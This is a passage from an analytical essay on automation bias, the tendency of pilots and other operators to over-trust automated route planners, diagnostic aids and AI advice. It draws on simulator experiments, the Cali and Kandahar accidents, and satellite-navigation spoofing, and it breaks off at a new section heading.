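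The same team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, drew on both groups and concluded that a suggestion that arrives while a person is still working out the problem can change how they assess the situation, as well as which answer they pick. A human in the loop is then a less independent check than designers had assumed.

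As one remedy, Layton's team proposed that the computer offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to compare them. In *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid*, Watts, Christmann and colleagues (2012) tested a related idea for emergencies, a sortable list of landing options. The list improved pilots' choice of site in most cases, but they took longer on average to decide.

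### Twenty seconds to replan

Taking longer to decide is a problem when a threat appears ahead of the aircraft. In *Interaction of automation and time pressure in a route replanning task*, Johnson, Kuchar and colleagues (2002) report two experiments in which the map changed suddenly and people had to move a route's points before time ran out. The time limits ranged from 20 to 55 seconds in one experiment and 20 to 125 seconds in the other.

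People worked with one of four levels of help. The computer gave no help, reduced the route's exposure to hazards, made sure the route met the limits on fuel and arrival time, or did both. The task resembles military route planning, where a route has to avoid missiles and still reach the target on time.

The less time people had, the more automation helped them. People with partial automation made more routing errors than people with full automation or none, probably because a route that solves half the problem looks finished, and the person has to find what is missing and fix it without breaking the part that works. With full automation, participants were reluctant to change the suggested route even when they could have improved it significantly.

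These results make a simple warning against trusting the computer hard to defend, because an operator with 20 seconds may do better to accept a decent route than to look for a superior one. But an operator in a hurry has no quick way to tell a decent route from one that will fail because a radar is missing from the computer's data.

People can have trouble improving on a planner's model even when they know it is wrong. In *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support* (2011), Cummings, Marquez and Roy asked 34 people, mostly graduate students, to draw walking routes for astronauts on the Moon. A computer scored each route, and participants could then adjust the route. In some trials, the researchers told participants that the scoring model was inaccurate and showed them examples of the error.

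With an accurate model, only 2 percent of final routes were worse than the participant's first attempt. With an inaccurate model, 18 percent were worse when the goal was to save time, and 35 percent when the goal combined the astronaut's energy use with good lighting. The routes that got worse did so by an average of 17 percent when the goal was time and 3 percent when it was energy and lighting. Participants kept adjusting without knowing when they had reached the best route. So a warning that the model is inaccurate may be enough to make someone change the route, but it doesn't give them the correct model.

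### Showing the reason for a detour

If a route line shows too little, the computer could also display its reason for the route. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* with 60 participants from a US university. Each guided a simulated convoy of one crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone through a city. A software agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, which the participant accepted or rejected. Participants also answered messages from a command post and watched camera feeds for armed civilians.

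RoboLeader made 18 recommendations over three missions, and six were wrong. Participants could always have identified the wrong ones from the map and the command messages. Some participants saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. Others also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third group saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

| What RoboLeader showed | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | Average trust score |
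|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.80 | 58.6 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 1.05 | 54.4 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.80 | 61.6 |

People accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations when they were given no reason for them, but about a fifth when they were given one. They also rejected slightly more correct recommendations when given a reason, but the increase was well within what chance could produce. This matters because a person can catch more errors just by rejecting more of everything, as the example of the suspicious pilot showed.

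Adding the age of the report undid most of the gain. Wright and colleagues thought the extra item created ambiguity, which people resolved by deferring to the agent. After a later analysis that included eye movements, Wright, Chen and colleagues judged in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017) that the fullest display had more likely overwhelmed people than made them complacent. This is awkward for designers of threat displays, because pilots would want to know a report's age. A mobile radar reported an hour ago may have moved. But "one hour" doesn't tell a novice whether to believe the report, and the participants were novices, with an average age of 21 and about an hour and a half of training.

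People gave the lowest average trust score to the display with which they accepted the fewest errors. They gave the highest to a display with which they accepted more than twice as many. An air force that chose a route planner by asking its pilots which one they trusted could therefore buy the worse one.

The experiment has limits. The groups differed significantly in how many wrong recommendations they accepted, but not in their total number of correct decisions. A third of the advice was wrong, far more than would be acceptable from an operational planner. And once a participant had acknowledged a recommendation, the vehicles stopped until the participant decided, whereas a missile battery would not pause in combat.

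These experiments date from 1994 to 2016, and newer work adds less than one would hope. In *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, Plonski, Patel and colleagues (2025) separate kinds of pressure that earlier research combined, including a short time limit, a period of waiting, and being told to hurry. That distinction would help in interpreting Johnson's results, but the participants planned and traced their own routes, so the study doesn't measure whether people accept a computed one. Evidence about how fighter pilots respond to a computed route around missiles still has to come largely from airline pilots, students and accidents.

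### The wrong beacon at Cali

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 flew into a mountain while approaching Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. The aircraft, a civilian Boeing 757, was working normally. Colombia's civil aviation authority traced the accident partly to a route that the flight management computer produced after a single keystroke and a confirmation.

The crew had planned to fly past the airport and land from the south. The controller offered them a direct approach from the north, and they accepted, which left them too high and short of time. An earlier command to fly direct to Cali had also removed the beacons along the way from their display, including one that the controller wanted them to report passing.

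The pilots decided to head for a beacon called Rozo, near the runway. The approach chart identified it with the letter R, so one of them typed R into the computer. But the database stored Rozo under its full name, and the beacon at the top of the list for R was Romeo, near Bogotá, more than 100 nautical miles away. The airline's procedures required the pilot to check the beacon's position and get the other pilot's agreement before selecting it, but he did neither. The autopilot began a long left turn to the east, towards the mountains.

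The compass showed the turn, and the crew knew that Cali lay to the south. Within about a minute they noticed something was wrong and turned back to the right. But they were still descending, and a ridge now stood between them and the valley. When the ground proximity warning sounded, they applied full power and pulled up with the speed brakes still extended, but hit the mountain seconds later.

The crew doubted the computer's route fairly quickly, but they kept descending while they worked out where they were. The investigators faulted them for not going back to basic radio navigation once the computer's guidance had become confusing. By the time the crew rejected the route, they had followed it for a minute, which had put the aircraft in a place where the obvious correction was deadly.

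In the Cali crash, the computer carried out the pilot's command, which makes the case different from one in which a computer recommends a bad route. The error came partly from a database that didn't match the chart. In 2000, a federal jury in Miami assigned 75 percent of the responsibility to the airline, 17 percent to Jeppesen, which supplied the database, and 8 percent to Honeywell, which made the computer.

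### A new battery in Afghanistan

A wrong position can be even harder to spot than a wrong turn, because it is only a string of digits. On 5 December 2001, a US B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on American and Afghan troops north of Kandahar. The bomb killed three US Special Forces soldiers and at least five of their Afghan allies, and wounded many others, including Hamid Karzai, Afghanistan's new interim leader.

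The Washington Post reported in March 2002 how the coordinates had gone wrong. An American air controller had used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the position of a Taliban target, first in minutes and seconds for a Navy jet, then in decimal degrees for the bomber. The battery then died. He replaced it, not knowing that the receiver reset to its own position after a battery change, and read those coordinates to the bomber's crew.

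The receiver correctly displayed its own position, and the controller mistook it for the target's. The digits gave him little help in noticing the error. A hundredth of a degree of latitude is only about 1.1 kilometres, so the coordinates of two places a short walk apart can share the same whole degrees and first decimal and differ only in the later digits, which a tired person is most likely to skim.

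The coordinates would have been easy to check. The controller could have compared them with his own position or plotted them on a map. The bomber's crew could have asked for the target's distance and direction from friendly troops and checked that the coordinates matched. Reading the numbers back over the radio would have caught a slip of the tongue but not this mistake, because the crew would have correctly repeated the wrong position. The bomb's guidance couldn't catch it either, and an accurate weapon makes this kind of error worse.

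### Spoofed satellite navigation

In the Afghan case, the receiver calculated its own position correctly, but a spoofer transmits counterfeit satellite signals so that a receiver calculates a false one.

A receiver measures how long the signal from each satellite takes to arrive, and converts the time to a distance:

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × receiver clock error

A satellite navigation receiver has to solve for its three position coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from four satellites. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a spoofer that shifts the apparent arrival times by different amounts, each of a few microseconds, can move the calculated position by a kilometre or more. Jamming drowns out the satellites, and the receiver usually shows that the signals are lost. Under spoofing, the receiver may have a full set of strong signals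 that agree with one another, so coherence, in Mosier's sense, doesn't protect a pilot who looks only at the satellite data.

To check a satellite position, a pilot needs a source that doesn't depend on the satellites. Inertial navigation measures the aircraft's accelerations and turns and uses them to calculate its position from a known starting point. An airliner's system typically drifts by about a nautical mile an hour. After two hours, a pilot could use it to spot a false position 30 miles away immediately, but might miss one that had crept off by a mile. Many aircraft also use satellite positions to correct the inertial ones, so a false satellite position can corrupt the inertial position too. Radio beacons on the ground, the aircraft's own radar, a controller's radar and the view outside all remain independent, where they are available. Military receivers can use encrypted signals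 that a spoofer can't generate without the key, although an attacker may still record real signals and rebroadcast them with a delay.

In September 2023, OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in flight operations, published the example of a business jet that lost reliable satellite and inertial navigation over Iraq on its way to Dubai. The crew realised there was a problem because the autopilot started turning left and right, a warning they would not have had if the aircraft had drifted smoothly off course. They asked a controller for headings and found that they were about 80 nautical miles off track and had nearly entered Iranian airspace without permission.

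Official figures show that interference with satellite navigation has become common. In June 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the airline association IATA announced joint measures against it, citing IATA data that showed losses of GPS signal had risen by 220 percent between 2021 and 2024. Sweden's transport agency received 55 reports of interference in 2023 and 733 in roughly the first eight months of 2025. Such counts include a lot of jamming, and they depend on crews filing reports, so they miss crews who never noticed a false position. They also don't measure how often crews followed a false position before noticing it, which matters most here.

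Spoofing can also push crews towards the opposite error, doubting a warning that is correct. After Cali, airlines adopted warning systems that compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map, which give crews much more time than the system on Flight 965 did. But many of these systems get the position from satellites, so a spoofed aircraft at cruising height may get an urgent "pull up" warning for a mountain that isn't there. Europe's regulator has warned crews about these false alerts. A pilot who has had several in a month has good reason to doubt the next one, even at night in a valley, where the danger may be real.

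## Why operators stop checking the underlying data

Most cockpit equipment is right nearly every time, so the people who work with it gradually stop comparing its output with the raw data. A pilot who keeps getting false terrain warnings, by contrast, learns to doubt them. When operators act on a wrong output, they may never have looked at the data that contradicted it, they may have noticed the conflict but given the output too much weight, or they may have looked at the data without taking it in.

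An observer may be unable to tell whether an operator didn't look at the underlying data, looked without taking it in, or took it in but gave it the wrong weight. Jovchevski and colleagues describe not looking as the weak form of automation bias and misplaced weight as the strong form. Looking without taking anything in fits neither, because the operator consulted the data but never noticed a conflict. Most of the evidence that separates the three explanations comes from simulators, where researchers can plant a fault and record how people respond.

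### Looking less often

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the other systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88 percent or about 56 percent. For the rest, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

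After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with steady reliability caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people using one whose reliability kept changing caught roughly four fifths. The two kinds of routine were about equally reliable overall, so average reliability doesn't explain the gap. The changing routine did badly in every other ten-minute stretch, which may have kept people checking.

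When monitoring was their only task, the participants detected malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They stopped looking when steering and fuel management competed for their attention. A single-seat fighter pilot always has other tasks to attend to. The later review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

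Competing tasks may not be the only reason operators stop checking. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading a heart trace or looking for cancer on a scan. Checking a scan is much harder than seeing that a gauge needle has left its normal range, so a difficult check may discourage people from checking, as a second task does.

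Skitka's experiment shows how much people lose by checking less, and what they gain. Half of the students had an automated monitor, which failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six of them, it gave no prompt when it should have. On the other six, it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had told these students that the gauges and map were always accurate but the monitor was not.

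| Events | Average correct with the monitor | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Monitor silent when it should have prompted (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Monitor gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 follows from the totals, since students without a monitor had no wrong instruction to obey. They also noticed almost every event that the monitor did not report, while students with it missed about two in five. Both groups had the same task and gauges, so the monitor's presence accounts for the difference.

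Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) argued that the disparity should cause alarm about modern cockpit design. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that the monitor's value depended on how serious each kind of mistake was. It gained the students about 11 correct responses and lost them about 6, a net benefit unless a mistake on one of the monitor's failures was more than about 1.8 times as serious as any other mistake. That threshold is easily exceeded in an aircraft, where shutting down a healthy engine is far worse than reporting a waypoint late.

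Excessive trust in the monitor doesn't explain these errors very well, because the students underrated its accuracy. On average, they thought about 82 percent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent. They still followed about four of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Differences between students suggest that feeling relieved of responsibility for the gauges and map contributed more to commission errors than opinions about the monitor's reliability did. Students who felt that the monitor let them hand over this responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer, with a correlation of −0.44. (One sentence in Skitka's summary reverses the link with reliability, but her correlations support the direction given here.)

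To find out whether people had overlooked the gauges or had seen and discounted them, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario that included both the gauge readings and the computer's report. In it, they were flying an airliner and had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

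The average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). When one source was more reliable, the great majority followed it. Similar stories about a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight task had made commission errors because they acted before checking the gauges.

That conclusion fits her data, but the test is undemanding. The students had just read both readings, with a reliability figure for each, which is most of what a pilot fails to do. The average also hides differences between students. In the airliner story, scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so many students leaned moderately towards the gauges or the computer, and the two groups cancelled out.

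People who learn to check an aid more carefully may do so for only one of its functions. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms in training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Experiencing missed alarms made people watch more closely for faults the alarm had missed and make fewer omission errors, but it did not make them check the aid's diagnoses more carefully or follow wrong ones less often. Similarly, a pilot who has learned that the fused picture can miss an aircraft may still accept the identities it gives to those it shows.

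### Target cues and the dangers they hide

An accurate cue can also reduce checking by drawing attention away from everything else in view. Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied this in several experiments around 2000. People searched simulated terrain for military targets, using a helmet-mounted or hand-held display that marked the locations of ordinary targets such as tanks and soldiers but not land mines. Occasionally the terrain also contained an uncued nuclear device, which participants were told to report before anything else.

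The cues helped people find the cued targets, but people were more likely to miss the nuclear device when it appeared alongside a cued target than alongside an uncued one. People who have found one target often search less carefully for another, with or without a machine. But another target was present in both cases, so the cue itself seems to have made the difference.

The advice in this situation is correct, since the symbol marks a real tank. An evaluation that measured only how quickly and accurately people found cued targets would rate the display a success. Similarly, a pilot using a fused display can concentrate on a clearly marked hostile aircraft and miss the flash of a missile launch outside the canopy.

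### Giving the machine too much weight

In a process-control simulation, researchers let people get used to an aid that made perfect diagnoses, then either removed it without warning or had it make a wrong diagnosis. Both changes hurt performance, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more, which should not happen if people only looked less at the data. Lack of practice can't explain the difference either, because both groups had come to depend on the aid in the same way. The wrong diagnosis did harm of its own, either by outweighing the evidence or by ending the search for it.

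An older cockpit experiment leaves the same ambiguity. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a simulated engine fire in which Mosier and others had an automated checklist wrongly advise pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots who used it complied, while only a quarter of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The automated checklist clearly influenced the pilots, but the percentages don't show whether those who complied had read the engine instruments.

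Researchers can remove the ambiguity by asking for the person's judgement before showing them the machine's. Jovchevski and colleagues rely on an experiment by Rosbach and others (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment and adopted the AI's. Switching improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse, so the experts replaced a correct judgement with wrong advice in about 7 percent of all assisted estimates.

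Jovchevski and colleagues treat those 38 cases as a close match for strong automation bias. But switching helped almost as often as it hurt. If each switch had been equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. It isn't very strange for an expert who is unsure of an estimate made by eye to switch to a second opinion that is about as good. These experts also had no equivalent of a normal engine gauge to contradict the advice.

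The clearest sign that people give AI advice too much weight comes from a game that involved no machinery. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Klingbeil and others (2024) showed people a stranger's record of past choices and asked whether he was likely to cooperate. Some then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Among those who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated without advice, and 44 percent cooperated when AI advice encouraged them to. The expert's advice had no significant effect.

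The players had their own assessment and no evidence that the AI was any good, so they gave weight to the label alone. Pilots know much more about their equipment than these players knew about the AI, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to them. The result is still good evidence that people can notice a conflict between their own assessment and a machine's and still favor the machine's.

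People may favour automated aids before they have used one. In work by Dzindolet and others that Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Learning why the aid might make mistakes increased participants' trust in it, even though the researchers had told them that it had made twice as many errors as they had made themselves. Knowing the reason for an error may make it seem like an exception, so a pilot who can explain last week's false track could trust the display more than its record justifies.

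Some errors that look like deference to a machine may come from a preference for action. In Skitka's reactor story, either the computer or the gauges indicated that a shutdown was needed, while the other source showed nothing wrong. Students leaned towards the computer when it indicated a shutdown (0.36 on the same scale) and almost equally strongly towards the gauges when they did (−0.38). In the flight task, the monitor recommended action, while the instruments usually gave no reason to act. An experiment in which the machine always recommends action can't separate a bias towards machines from a bias towards action, and this distinction matters for recommendations such as "engage".

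### Looking without seeing

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin used a simulated spacecraft life-support system to study what people look at before accepting an automated aid's diagnosis. Operators had to call up each reading, so the computer could record which ones they had looked at. Each type of fault affected particular readings, so the researchers also knew which ones operators needed to see to confirm or refute a diagnosis. The aid diagnosed faults correctly for a while and then got one wrong.

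Some of the operators who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped readings they needed, but others had called up every one. When the researchers looked more closely at this second group, who had appeared to discount the evidence, at least some seemed to have kept opening the readings out of routine while no longer paying attention to what they showed. The researchers called this "looking-but-not-seeing". After a further experiment, they concluded that incomplete checking, discounting and inattentive looking can all produce commission errors.

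It is much less certain how many errors each of them causes. A computer log shows that a number was on the screen, and an eye tracker can show that the operator looked at it, but neither records whether he understood it. An experiment with airline pilots showed that asking him afterwards isn't reliable either.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes an experiment in which 25 experienced pilots of computerised airliners each flew a simulator alone. The automation made mistakes that the pilots could see on their displays. 44 percent of the pilots missed an incorrectly loaded altitude, 48 percent missed a heading change that the automation failed to carry out properly, and 71 percent missed a wrongly loaded radio frequency, the least dangerous of the three errors.

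The simulator also produced a false message that an engine was on fire, while the engine's other indications stayed normal. Every pilot who received the message eventually shut the engine down, although the pilots said in a questionnaire that a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. When they described their decisions afterwards, about two thirds remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

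The false memories may have formed when a pilot who believed the message glanced at the instruments and saw what he expected, or when he ignored them and later filled in what a careful pilot would have noticed. Mosier and colleagues found only that the pilots tended to remember cues they would have expected, which fits either explanation.

These memories complicate accident inquiries because a pilot who says he cross-checked a warning may be sincere but wrong. Investigators therefore need recorded data to establish what the instruments showed, but even that data doesn't show where he looked. This makes it risky to classify an error as weak or strong automation bias from a crew's own account, especially when the crew knows it was supposed to check.

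### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time and attention, and an operator who verified every symbol would never get round to doing anything else. The decision to check one output comes down to an inequality. Checking pays when:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the machine is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the harm from acting on the error, and c is the harm caused by making the check. L and c can be in any unit of harm, as long as both use the same one. Suppose d is 0.8, L is 1,000 and c is 5. If the machine is wrong once in 100 outputs, the expected benefit of a check is 8, which is greater than c. If the machine is wrong only twice in 1,000 outputs, the expected benefit is 1.6 and the check isn't worth making. The benefit equals c when p is 0.00625, or one error in 160 outputs.

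| Situation | p | d | L | c | p × d × L | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable machine | 0.01 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| More reliable machine | 0.002 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 5 | 1.6 | No |
| More reliable machine, graver loss | 0.002 | 0.8 | 10,000 | 5 | 16 | Yes |
| Fairly reliable machine, operator in a hurry | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 10 | 4 | No |

Time pressure makes checking less worthwhile by changing both sides of the inequality. Each second matters more, so c rises, and a hurried glance reveals less than a proper look, so d falls. If c doubles and d halves, a check is worthwhile only if the machine is wrong at least once in 40 outputs.

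Better reliability can also improve safety less than expected. The fairly reliable machine is wrong 10 times in 1,000, but the operator checks everything and catches 80 percent of the errors, so he acts on 2 wrong outputs. The more reliable machine is wrong only 2 times in 1,000, so he sensibly stops checking and acts on both. The machine is five times as reliable, but the only benefit is that the operator saves time. The time saved may justify the new machine, but an air force that bought it to reduce mistakes would not get the result it wanted.

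Checking can also do harm if it leads the operator to reject correct output. Suppose noisy raw data makes him wrongly reject one correct output in 100, with a loss of 500 each time. This adds an average loss of about 5 to every check. Even with the fairly reliable machine, each check would then lose about 10 to gain 8.

The machine's error rate is the hardest quantity for an operator to know. If the machine is wrong once in 100 outputs and a check catches 80 percent of errors, 100 checks in a row still have a 45 percent chance of finding none. If it is wrong twice in 1,000 outputs, the chance is 85 percent. An operator with 100 clean checks therefore can't tell which machine he has, although he should check only the first. He learns even less about the error rate once he stops checking.

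An average error rate can also mislead an operator. If 980 of 1,000 tracks are in clear conditions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the other 20 are under jamming, each with a 1 in 20 chance, about 2 of the 1,000 tracks will be wrong on average. An operator who goes by that average won't check any of them. But about half of the expected errors are among the 20 jammed tracks, and checking one of those has an expected benefit of 40 against a downside of 5. An operator with calibrated trust would check only those 20, if the display showed which they were.

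People seem to treat following a machine differently from contradicting it. In *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, Günzler and Manzey start from evidence that people accept a little uncertainty when they obey an alarm but not when they go against it. This could be sensible, because ignoring a real fire usually does more harm than responding to a false alarm, or it could be a general preference for complying. Either way, access to raw data helps less than a designer might hope if people mainly use it when they already want to disagree.

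### Bias or reasonable reliance?

If skipping a check is often the right decision, some of what researchers call bias may be good sense. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this argument about complacency in 2000. A person responsible for several instruments can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divided their attention perfectly would sometimes miss a fault on another. To prove complacency, researchers would therefore need more than a missed fault. They would have to work out how often a well-informed operator should look at each instrument, then show that people looked less often than that.

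This is a serious objection to the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, which measured how many malfunctions people caught, not how often they should have looked. The people whose routine kept changing caught far more while doing the same three tasks, so better detection was possible. The other participants' checking is defensible only if the extra catches weren't worth the attention they took, which a detection rate alone can't show.

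Skitka's results further support the defence, since the students with the monitor scored about as well as they would have by simply obeying it. That looks like a reasonable policy for someone who is also trying to track a moving target with a joystick. But the experiment counted every mistake equally, so a policy that suited the students may be terrible for a missile crew, for whom some mistakes are far worse than others.

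Jovchevski and colleagues consider a similar objection to strong automation bias. Deferring to the system seems rational for someone who doubts his own judgement and knows that the system has usually been right. If such cases don't count as bias, strong automation bias covers only people who follow the machine despite being nearly certain that it is wrong, and there may be hardly any of them.

They reply that whether trust is excessive depends on what the system can do, not on how confident the person feels. In their example, a loan officer believes, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data includes too few people with such incomes, but he defers to the system because it has generally been accurate. His low confidence doesn't excuse him, because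 he had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

The example is convincing because of what the officer knew. Jovchevski and colleagues put too much weight on outcomes when they suggest that an incorrect decision would justify calling him biased. Someone who sensibly relies on a system that is right 95 times in 100 will still get five bad outcomes, so we can learn little about that person from one of them. The officer would have been just as careless if the applicant had later defaulted.

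They are more convincing about what evidence an operator can fairly be expected to use. They count information as accessible only if someone with the expertise his role requires could recognise it as contradictory, and they exclude information that is technically available but unreasonably hard for him to get. In terms of the inequality, they excuse the operator when c is too high. By that standard, a pilot with four seconds to act is probably not biased if he ignores a confidence figure that he has to move a cursor to see. They also accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it clearly outperforms people at something they cannot verify.

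Researchers can distinguish bias from reasonable reliance by watching how operators respond when conditions change. An operator who relies on a machine sensibly should check more when he learns that a radar is being jammed, when a mistake would kill people instead of wasting fuel, or when a new display makes checking quicker. If he checks just as rarely as before, he is following a habit. Researchers could also change only the label on the advice's source, leaving the advice and its accuracy the same. A sensible operator should then give the advice the same weight.

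By this measure, the evidence is mixed. The participants in Bahner's experiment responded reasonably to the failures they had experienced. Their continued trust in the diagnoses wasn't obviously foolish either, since the missed alarms were little evidence of whether the diagnoses were accurate. Klingbeil's players look biased because a label with no evidence of accuracy behind it changed their decisions.

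The airline pilots are harder to judge, because an engine fire is an emergency and waiting for more evidence is risky. But checking the other engine indications takes very little time, shutting down a healthy engine is serious, and the pilots themselves said the message alone wasn't enough. They didn't meet a standard they accepted, which is better evidence of bias than not meeting one a researcher had chosen.

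Opening every reading without taking it in is the hardest behaviour to defend as reasonable, because it takes more time than skipping the check and makes the operator no more likely to catch the error.

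## Time pressure, the type of advice and the training of the user

People check equipment less when it is reliable, and an air force can't prevent that. But it can choose whether a display gives pilots information or a recommendation, and how to train the people who use it. It has less control over how much time they have to decide, since that often depends on the enemy.

### Information or a recommendation

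Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, compared information with recommendations in a targeting simulation. Eighteen participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to attack it, while handling a second task. One aid listed the possible pairings of enemy and friendly units without indicating which was best. Three others recommended a decision. One ranked all the pairings, one showed the top three, and one showed only the best.

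The researchers also varied how often the aids were right, from 60 to 80 percent of the time. When the aids worked, people decided faster than without help. When a more reliable aid failed, accuracy fell more with any of the three aids that made recommendations than with the plain list. Failures of the less reliable aids reduced accuracy with both the recommendations and the list.

The result for the ranked list is surprising because people who had it could see every pairing, just as they could with the plain list, and only the order was different. Layton and colleagues proposed showing pilots more than one route, but this may therefore do little good if the computer also ranks the routes.

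*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 other experiments and found a similar pattern. As machines took over more of the work, people generally performed better in routine conditions and worse when the automation failed, and they tended to know less about what was going on. The harm was most likely to appear where a machine went from interpreting information to recommending an action, the step from the second stage of automation to the third.

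So the better design depends on how often the machine is wrong. Take some invented figures for how often operators decide correctly:

| | With information only | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 88% | 95% |
| Machine wrong | 80% | 50% |

The recommendation gains 7 correct decisions per 100 when the machine is right and loses 30 per 100 when it is wrong. If r is the share of cases in which the machine is right, the recommendation produces more correct decisions when:

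7r > 30(1 − r)

This holds when r is above about 0.81. If a mistake made when the machine's output is wrong does five times as much harm as any other mistake, the 30 becomes 150, and the machine must be right about 96 percent of the time for its recommendation to be worth having.

On a real display, it can be hard to tell whether a symbol is information or a recommendation. The label "hostile" is an interpretation, but it works as a recommendation to fire if the rules of engagement let a pilot fire at anything with that label. A commander can therefore turn information into a recommendation by changing a rule, even if the software stays the same.

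### Deciding against the clock

In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, argued that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has given them a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. She therefore advised against high levels of automation in military command and air traffic control, where conditions change quickly and no aid is perfectly reliable. She thought such levels suited rigid tasks in which the system was unlikely to fail.

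This can be true even though, in the route-planning experiments by Johnson and colleagues, automation helped people most when they had the least time. A lack of time makes good advice more valuable and, by the checking inequality, bad advice harder to catch.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) extended their analysis of the tumour-cell experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*. The 28 pathology experts judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

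Wrong advice overturned a right answer in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, the experts' final answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure made the errors more severe, but they did not test whether this difference was statistically significant. The errors varied widely, and with only 19 cases in each group, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

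There was stronger evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely). The difference was statistically significant but small. If an expert's own estimate were 20 percent and the AI's estimate were 40 percent, the expert's final answer at those averages would be about 29.6 percent without the countdown and 30.8 percent with it.

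Rosbach and colleagues suggest that this extra reliance explains the larger errors, but it looks too small to do so. Even if the AI's estimate were 100 points from the expert's own, moving 6 percent further towards it would add only 6 points of error, and the gap was more than 8 points. Either reliance rose much more in those 38 cases than on average, or something else explains part of the gap.

Relying on the AI also seems to have been sensible on the whole:

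| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Expert with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Experts were more accurate with the AI and a ten-second countdown than they had been alone with no countdown. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the round with the AI always came second. Still, requiring hurried experts to ignore the AI would probably have made them less accurate.

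More experienced experts relied less on the AI, with each step up a four-step scale of experience associated with a drop in reliance of about 0.06, the same size as the effect of the countdown. That doesn't make them better users of the AI, since someone who moves less towards every estimate gives up good advice along with bad. Confidence wasn't a sign of independent judgement, because experts tended to have relied more on the AI for the answers they felt more confident about.

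Applying the size of these effects to a cockpit would be risky. In the earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues review, one study found that time pressure increased dependence on automation and another found that it reduced it. They also point out that pathologists normally feel hurried because of the number of cases waiting, not because of a countdown. A pilot may face both kinds of pressure at once while also flying the aircraft.

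### F-16 pilots and a confidence score

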